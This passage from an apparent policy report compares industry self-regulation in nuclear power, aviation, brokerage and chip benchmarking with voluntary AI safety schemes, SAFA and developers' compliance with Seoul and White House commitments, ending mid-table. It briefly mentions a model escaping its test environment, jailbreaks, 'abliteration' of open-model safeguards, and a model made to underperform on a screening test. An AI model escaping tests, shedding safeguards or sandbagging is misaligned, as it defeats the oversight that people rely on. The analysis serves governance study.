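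A regulator may respond to good self-regulation by doing less itself. The NRC carried out 10 special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was making similar evaluations. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. But Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, was defending plans for fewer inspections by saying that the industry's safety culture was strong. If INPO is effective partly because plants fear the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken INPO as well as the NRC's own oversight.

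The NRC's special inspections examined how managers ran a plant. One in 1984 failed to reveal the weaknesses behind a later series of equipment failures at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, so the NRC replaced the special inspections with ones that also covered the hardware. This is an argument for having AI auditors test the model themselves instead of only reading the developer's procedures.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power, because every utility is a member, leaving none for comparison. According to Camacho, 1998 research at MIT that modelled INPO's effects found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020),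 from the industry's trade association, NEI, lists both INPO and a strong independent regulator among the causes of improvement.

INPO may also struggle to keep its full membership as new companies enter the industry. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, a start-up, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Another start-up, Oklo, hoped to join that year. Many reactor developers are years away from generating electricity, so they may still join. But an accident at a start-up that had not joined would hurt every utility in INPO.

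*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers face a collective risk similar to that of nuclear utilities, which gives them a reason to police one another. But they also compete much more directly than most utilities do. An engineer who inspects another utility's reactor may learn a better maintenance routine, usually without anyone losing business, whereas a researcher who inspected a rival's unreleased model might learn the method that made it good. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably need independent evaluators, or at least strict limits on what borrowed staff could do when they returned to their employers.

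### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA is a better recipient than the FAA because it can't punish the people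 who report.

Airlines pool data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which began in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines flight-recorder data and staff reports from airlines that together operate nearly all American commercial flights. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's but can't look up a named competitor's. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part and has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish airlines.

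An airline that stays out doesn't get the comparison, so this information is a club benefit. Joining costs fairly little, since airlines already collect much of the data for their own use. Compliance is also easier to check than in most voluntary schemes, because aircraft record their flights automatically and an airline can't omit an awkward landing simply by not writing it down. Airlines aren't graded, so they have less incentive to cheat than a company taking a test it can fail.

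These voluntary programmes supplement compulsory ones. Federal regulations require commercial airlines to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards (Prinzel, 2024). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites aviation as a model of mandatory incident reporting but calls the analogy with AI imperfect. AI capabilities change quickly, and experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

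AI developers could pool their near misses in the same way. If a model found a way out of its test environment, for example, the developer could report how it happened to a neutral organisation, which would warn the others. But anonymity would be much harder to provide, because rivals could often guess which of six AI developers had written a report, while an unnamed airline is hidden among dozens. To hide the source, the organisation might have to combine several incidents or delay its warning, which would make the warning less useful.

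The AI industry has built an incident-reporting system called SAFE, which appeared a week after the alliance behind it formed. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a commentary by a pilot, acknowledges the speed and technical skill of such industry efforts but warns against postponing questions of legitimacy and participation. The private body that coordinates internet names and addresses took roughly 20 years to settle those questions.

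### Brokerage

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, as INPO's do, but they have much less choice about joining. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. Firms could instead choose direct regulation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, until Congress removed that option in 1983.

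FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records, and its computers search trading data for signs of manipulation. It can fine a firm, ban an individual from the industry or expel a member. The findings of routine examinations generally stay confidential, but investors can look up a broker's disciplinary record in a free online database. This compromise is more useful to the public than INPO's almost complete secrecy.

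The SEC supervises FINRA by approving its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals against its penalties. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA wanted to expel, challenged FINRA in court. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, and the court doubted that a private organisation could have that power without a government check.

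FINRA is a poor precedent for a purely voluntary body, even though SAFA, the organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is modelled on it. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, while an AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling the same model. FINRA also has much better protection from antitrust suits than an ordinary trade association, because the SEC reviews its actions. An AI body could copy FINRA's examinations and public disciplinary records without a new law, but it would need one to compel developers to accept them.

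### MLPerf and AILuminate

Makers of AI chips run MLPerf, a common test of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, though no law requires it. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 130 members, organises the test and publishes the rules. In the inference tests, which measure how fast a system runs a trained model, standard software sends the queries and records the response times.

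*Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports that a record 24 organisations took part in the April 2026 round of inference tests. But 14 of them were Nvidia partners that submitted results on Nvidia hardware, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, so more than half the participants were testing the same company's chips.

Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google, a founding member of MLCommons, didn't submit its current AI chip. Google also skipped the previous round, after submitting an older chip in April 2025. AMD took part but skipped the test on DeepSeek-R1, an advanced reasoning model, and said it intended to submit DeepSeek results in future. Only Nvidia's hardware had results for every model.

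The unravelling argument predicts that every chipmaker except the worst will take part, which evidently hasn't happened. Google may lose little by not taking part because it can let cloud customers try its chips. This would fit Lerner and Tirole's theory that the owner of an attractive product has less need for a strict outside evaluator.

Companies that do take part can choose the tests that make them look good. Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios in the April round of MLPerf, so their results were only partly comparable, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026). In a speed test, this mostly inconveniences buyers, but a safety standard that let each developer choose its tests could leave the most worrying ability unmeasured. Such a standard would therefore have to require members to run the full set.

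MLPerf's best feature for AI safety is that rivals check one another's results. Participants submit their results, code and logs by a common deadline. Before publication, they review one another's submissions and can object to anything that seems to break the rules. The submitter must then defend the result, correct it or withdraw it. MLCommons later publishes the code, so outsiders with the right hardware can try to repeat the test. Rivals know the usual tricks and would gain by exposing one, whereas Gujarat's auditors had the opposite incentive when polluters hired them.

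Reviewers in this process have to keep unpublished results confidential, and chipmakers don't need to reveal their chips' designs, but the process does expose some of the software behind a score. That software can be valuable. Nvidia made one system up to 2.7 times faster on a DeepSeek-R1 test in six months without changing the hardware. Chipmakers accept this exposure because a fast result helps them sell chips. AI developers could review one another's test logs similarly, but the logs from a biology test might contain dangerous instructions or reveal valuable elicitation methods. A reviewer also can't repeat a test on an unreleased model that only its developer has.

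MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first comprehensive industry standard for assessing the risk and reliability of AI products. The benchmark sends a chatbot a set of prompts, and specialised AI models judge which responses violate published guidelines. The chatbot then receives one of five grades. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means a system appears no riskier, within the scope of the test, than a reference group of accessible models. An unsafe chatbot could therefore get a good grade if the reference models were also unsafe.

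Take-up of AILuminate is difficult to compare with take-up of MLPerf. MLCommons has run AILuminate on publicly available systems from leading companies, which doesn't require the developers' help. A developer can therefore receive a grade even if it declines to join, so a grade doesn't show that it has agreed to anything. A better measure of participation would be the number of developers that have promised to submit every new model and publish the grade. Because AILuminate relies on public systems, it also can't replace a test before release.

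Several frontier models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades under ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For the draft version of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and withheld their names. Withholding names is fair while a test is unproven, but it prevents buyers from rewarding the safest model.

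### Lessons from chosen successes

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI. They think such initiatives can apply companies' expertise and resources to emerging risks. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. The consortia include the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI developers.

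Aviation and nuclear power support the claim that voluntary initiatives can work. They are much weaker evidence of how often such initiatives work, because Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety. Like the nuclear power initiative, Responsible Care followed a disaster that damaged a whole industry's reputation, but its members cut their emissions no faster than other companies.

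A wider search adds few cases. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* concludes that such self-governance is rare, partly because governments developed many of the most powerful technologies. It identified only seven cases as somewhat similar to AI development and analysed the six for which there was enough information. Six cases are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate.

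It is also unclear how much the voluntary arrangements contributed to the success in nuclear power and aviation. INPO has a regulator above it and an insurer that reads its reports, and the FAA already regulates the airlines that pool their data. Simpson and colleagues address some of their advice to regulators, so they don't treat industry consortia as sufficient on their own. RAND, which studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, also notes that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate for frontier AI. But it warns that overly strict government requirements could create barriers for small firms.

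MLPerf comes closest to showing what companies will do without a regulator or an insurer. Participating companies have kept a demanding test going since 2018 and let competitors inspect their work, but they take part when and where it suits them. They have a stronger commercial reason to publish their results than AI developers would have to publish safety results, since buyers pay directly for speed. A safety standard with MLPerf's rules would probably need large customers or insurers to insist on complete results, because otherwise the developers with the most worrying models could skip the round.

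## Which AI developers have joined and which have stayed out

AI developers have been almost as selective about safety schemes as chipmakers are about MLPerf, where they enter only the rounds that suit them. The table covers seven schemes in which developers have joined a body or made promises about their models. For the older schemes, it lists the early members and the main later additions.

| Scheme | Date | Members or signatories | Notable absentees | Does it require testing? |
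|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | No set test |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; nine more companies later | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Yes, but each company chooses the tests |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu; a few more later | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | Risk assessment before release; outside tests "as appropriate" |
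| Chinese AI safety commitments | December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | All Western developers | Yes, in general terms |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | More than 20 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta, large Chinese developers | Yes, for the most powerful models, usually with outside evaluators |
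| 2026 White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers | An outside auditor, but no set test |
| Paris call | November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers | Support for outside tests "where appropriate" |

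Anthropic and OpenAI have joined every scheme in the table except the Chinese one. Google has joined all of those except the Paris call, and Microsoft all except the 2026 accord. Meta signed in Seoul and both times at the White House, but it refused the EU code and did not sign in Paris.

### What the older schemes ask of their members

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation. It is small partly because only companies that build frontier models can join. It publishes guidance on testing and helps to fund safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, a benefit available only to members. But the Forum doesn't certify models or require members to run any particular test.

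In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised internal and external testing before they released any model more powerful than those already on the market. In Seoul the following year, they promised to assess each frontier model's risks and to publish the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. Both schemes are closer to pledges than to standards because they let each company choose its own tests, which probably made them easier to sign. The Seoul signatories include companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

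Most Chinese developers made their promises through domestic commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group with close ties to the government. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious weaknesses and be open about what the models can do. These promises resemble the Seoul ones, so DeepSeek's absence from the Western lists doesn't mean it has promised nothing. However, neither set of commitments specifies a common test, so outsiders can't use them to compare a Chinese model with an American one.

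The EU code is the most demanding scheme in the table and the least voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still obey the AI Act, and the code explains how to do that. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies, which is a club benefit supplied by the government. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Most signatories don't make models that large, so they joined without taking on the testing duties.

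Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. A list of full signatories would omit xAI, even though xAI accepted the same testing duties as Google and OpenAI.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

The 2026 accord followed a roundtable between company executives and President Trump, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its six signatories include Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, although both signed the White House commitments three years earlier. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration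 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies instead of xAI, presumably because the two have merged.

The Paris call has more signatories than the accord but fewer frontier developers. President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November, and about 50 people attended, some by video. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but Stanciuc reports that neither the United States nor China signed. Several of the companies that signed are not competing to build the most capable general model. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models.

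Governments have also published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six states, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or was left out by mistake. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

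The developers' duty to accept outside testing is weak. They promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives an evaluator a few days with each model could probably claim to comply without changing anything.

Other parts of the declaration require more of signatories, who agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could hold testing protocols and results, which would help supply the open protocols that most of the other schemes lack. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. An American company might hesitate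 to make that commitment, since several of the states that signed are more willing to regulate AI than the US government is. This is only a guess, but it could help explain why Google and Meta stayed out.

Google's absence does not reflect a general reluctance to join international initiatives. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that Google executives attended a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, along with executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind helped develop the principles. One of the ten is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so attending the reception committed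 a company to very little.

### SAFA, a standards body still on paper

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, would come closer to the kind of voluntary standard that economists have modelled. It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to examine the leading models before developers released them. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good engineers and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He suggested either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator.

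Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a joint body and drafted an executive order to set it up, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it failed to win enough support within the administration. 李, drawing on the same reporting by The Information in the Chinese article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the order ran into public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. That opposition may be why officials withheld their support. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved any further.

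The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, the three companies were reported to be planning to go ahead without government oversight.

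Under the plan, SAFA would have four main functions:

- It would support tests of models by third parties before release.
- It would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the promises that developers have already made into specific practices.
- It would set qualifications for outside auditors.

The second and third functions would address weaknesses in the earlier schemes, because a promise to "assess risks" is easier to check once someone has specified how to do it. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, though the working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

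Several important questions remained open in September, including whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to others, such as the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Some members of the working group doubted that the centre could handle more complex models, and there is some evidence to support them. The centre, now called CAISSI, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

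SAFA's enforcement powers were also undefined, and unlike FINRA it would have no law obliging companies to belong.

Meta was not expected to take part at first. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Meta signed the White House accord a few days after the SAFA report, which is consistent with that view because the accord calls for each company to set up its own controls and hire its own auditor. 李 adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, partly because "frontier model" had no settled definition. They could come under the standard later if their models reached a capability threshold that SAFA would set.

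No credible report that SAFA had launched had appeared by 4 December, although an unreliable website reported a formal launch in early October. The companies themselves were aiming for early 2027. At the end of 2026, SAFA should therefore count as a plan with three sponsors, and it is too early to call any company a free-rider for not having joined.

The number of sponsors matches the earlier six-developer example, in which three developers test and three free-ride, only by coincidence, since the example's costs and benefits were invented. A better test of the theory is its prediction that companies paying for a partial standard will ask for a law that covers their rivals. OpenAI has done so through its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who has urged the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body. But a company that sincerely feared accidents would ask for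 the same thing, so the request reveals little about OpenAI's motives.

### Where open models fall outside

Anyone can download an open model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The Paris call mentions one technique for removing them, "abliteration", and asks signatories to acknowledge the risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research. It doesn't tell developers to test, before publishing a model, how easily users can remove its safeguards.

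The US government's arrangements have a similar gap. In August 2026 the government introduced a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the text. It appears to be the framework for government cybersecurity evaluations that Tam lists in *United States* among the administration's voluntary, industry-led measures. The framework reportedly excludes open models. If so, a company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, even though it would then give up control over how people use the model. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has a rule to prevent this.

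Open models have often been less capable than the best closed ones, so testing the leading closed models may catch a new danger before it reaches an open model. But a model doesn't have to be the best to help somebody make a weapon, and a malicious user has good reason to prefer an open one, because no company can monitor what they ask it or close their account.

### Do demanding schemes have fewer members?

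The theory of strict and lenient clubs suggests that firms will be less willing to join schemes with stricter requirements. Comparing the choices of five American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) is a better way to check this than counting members, because the longest lists include many companies with no frontier model to test. All five signed the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord. Four accepted the safety chapter of the EU code, and only two signed the Paris call.

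The EU code has the most demanding requirements, yet it attracted twice as many of these companies as the Paris call, which leaves them much more freedom over testing. The most likely explanation is the AI Act. A company that refuses the code gains little if it has to satisfy the same regulator in some other way. A company that stays out of the Paris call faces no penalty and still benefits from any test protocols that the signatories publish.

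The host may also matter. An American company that refuses a White House invitation risks offending the government that buys its products, approves its mergers and controls its exports. Refusing the president of France is less risky. This explanation fits Meta well, which signed both White House agreements but neither of the European ones. It does not fit Microsoft, which signed in Paris but is missing from the accord.

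Seven schemes are too few to separate these influences. The schemes also differ in who could have joined. Meta could have signed the EU code but refused. Mistral, a French company, had little opportunity to sign an accord between the White House and American companies, so its absence is no evidence of its attitude to audits.

### Do the absentees share a business model?

Some developers may have stayed out because their business is based on open models. Meta built its reputation in AI by releasing such models, and it has refused or ignored three proposals. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release open models, and neither signed in Seoul or Paris. These companies would struggle to meet a standard that requires control over a model after release, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can quickly add a safeguard.

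But other companies with open models have joined. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris call, and Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs signed in Paris. Google, which stayed out of the Paris call, keeps its best models closed. For the Chinese companies, nationality seems a better explanation than business model, because they signed similar commitments at home and relations between the two governments are tense.

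An open business model helps predict which developers the organisers will leave out, since SAFA's first round and the August framework both reportedly omit many or all open models. It doesn't predict well which developers will refuse to sign. Those left out may be benefiting from their rivals' tests, but nobody has yet asked them to contribute.

### Would a standards body shut out smaller rivals?

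Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting a few companies write them. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs." A dominant firm supports an expensive rule because the rule hurts its competitors more.

An incumbent could use a fixed cost, such as a safety test, to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. A hypothetical $10 million test would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $50 million. The incumbent could also design the test around methods it already uses, so that its own staff would have little to change while a competitor would have to rebuild its procedures.

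A standard can exempt small developers, which is the usual reply to the complaint about cost. The EU code does this by limiting its safety chapter to models with systemic risk, and California's frontier AI law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These exemptions largely answer the complaint, and Cohere's conduct suggests that smaller companies will accept a flexible standard. Two months after Gomez's attack, Cohere signed the Paris call, under which outside evaluation need only be proportionate to the risk.

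Choosing a threshold is harder than the reply makes it sound. A revenue threshold spares a start-up that can't afford the test, but it would also spare a start-up with a dangerous model. SAFA's planned capability threshold would match the danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is capable enough to need testing. A short screening test could reduce the expense, with the full test reserved for models that do well on it. An outsider would have to run the screening, because a developer that wanted to avoid the full test would have a reason to make its model do badly on the short one.

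An exemption also doesn't determine who writes the rules. 李 reports concern that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models in particular might struggle to take part in setting the standards. 李 also quotes a person who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubts that such organisations will solve the problem. This person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to respond to public worry.

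Whether SAFA puts its members or outside developers at a disadvantage depends on whether customers require its certificates. If customers don't care about certificates and SAFA leaves out Meta and most open-model developers, then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will pay for tests while their rivals save the money. This is a free-riding problem, and it weakens the objection that SAFA is a cartel. The cartel objection becomes stronger if hospitals, banks and insurers start to insist on SAFA's approval. A developer outside the scheme would then lose customers, and an exemption from testing wouldn't help because the developer would still lack the certificate.

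A standards body could answer much of this objection by letting any developer apply for testing, including those below the threshold, and by charging smaller companies less. It could also reserve board seats for developers of open models and for people outside the industry. In September the three sponsors had not settled SAFA's membership rules, so they could still decide whether a company like Cohere would have a vote.

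## Whether AI developers kept their voluntary commitments

A list of signatories doesn't show which of them kept their commitments. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a document by a certain date, which is the simplest kind of promise to check.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would test its models, what results it would consider too dangerous and what it would do if it found them. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. They had until the AI summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 to publish, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

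Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR (2025) had listed the same twelve that March. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of every framework for *Silent Revision*.

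The publication dates suggest that the deadline made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Naver and Magic published theirs in June and July 2024. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published between 3 and 11 February 2025, and Nvidia followed on 17 February. Six companies are unlikely to have published in the same nine days by chance. However, xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and did not publish a final version until August.

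Of the other eight, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had delivered one. Some late signatories may have had little time, since the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials last added names on 7 February 2025. That might excuse some delay, but it hardly explains why a framework was still missing 19 months later.

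### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 are harder to check because they set no deadlines and mostly didn't require companies to publish anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, one indicator is whether the company offers rewards for such reports, and the other is whether its existing reward programme covers AI systems.

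Two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator, using what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For instance, companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying what that involved.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, although the abstracts of different versions of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%.

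Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, none received full marks, and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit 17%.) The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed tests covering every risk named in the commitments, and only those two had a documented way of giving the government non-public information about their models.

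The commitment with the highest average score, 92%, was to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Half the companies received the points automatically because they made no models that generate audio or images, but the other half still averaged 84%. All 16 companies also reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets the same zero as one that doesn't guard them at all. Withholding security details may even be prudent, since they could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

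The method can also score companies too highly. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any step in the right direction, even if a company's other conduct worked against it, so OpenAI's 83% is not the share of its promises that it kept.

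The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. That seems right, because the later group included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, for which a promise to guard the weights of a frontier model was much less relevant.

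Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The Forum's six members were the July signatories without Inflection, so this gap isn't separate evidence that joining an industry body helps. As with the chemical companies in Responsible Care, the comparison can't distinguish the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. The study also doesn't show whether any company did more than it would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they changed.

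### How much the frameworks promise

The Seoul commitments let each company write its own framework, so a company could deliver one on time and still promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

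Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

SaferAI, which did the grading, acknowledges that its criteria are aspirational. Some of its researchers had helped write the model framework behind the criteria, so the grades partly measured how far companies agreed with those researchers. SaferAI also discloses that it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A more basic limitation is that the criteria reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. For example, a company can earn points for promising an audit and then hire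 a weak auditor.

The rankings also depend on what the graders include. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Its 33 indicators, grouped into six areas, cover developers' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks.

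A broader index can give credit for good work that a company never promised to do. However, SaferAI stopped counting research papers and reports on individual models, partly because large companies publish more of them and could gain an advantage. Neither approach measures the share of its promises that a company has kept. A developer whose framework makes very few promises may have kept them all and still get a very low grade for the framework.

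Grades also go out of date. SaferAI gave its top mark to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Changes that companies didn't announce

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. To find out how often this happens and whether readers would notice, Zhu collected 43 framework files and nine related documents from the twelve developers. Seven of them had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, including new ones.

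A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement, to judge whether someone who read only that account would learn that the particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

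| Revision | Material changes | Identified | Only the general area named | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
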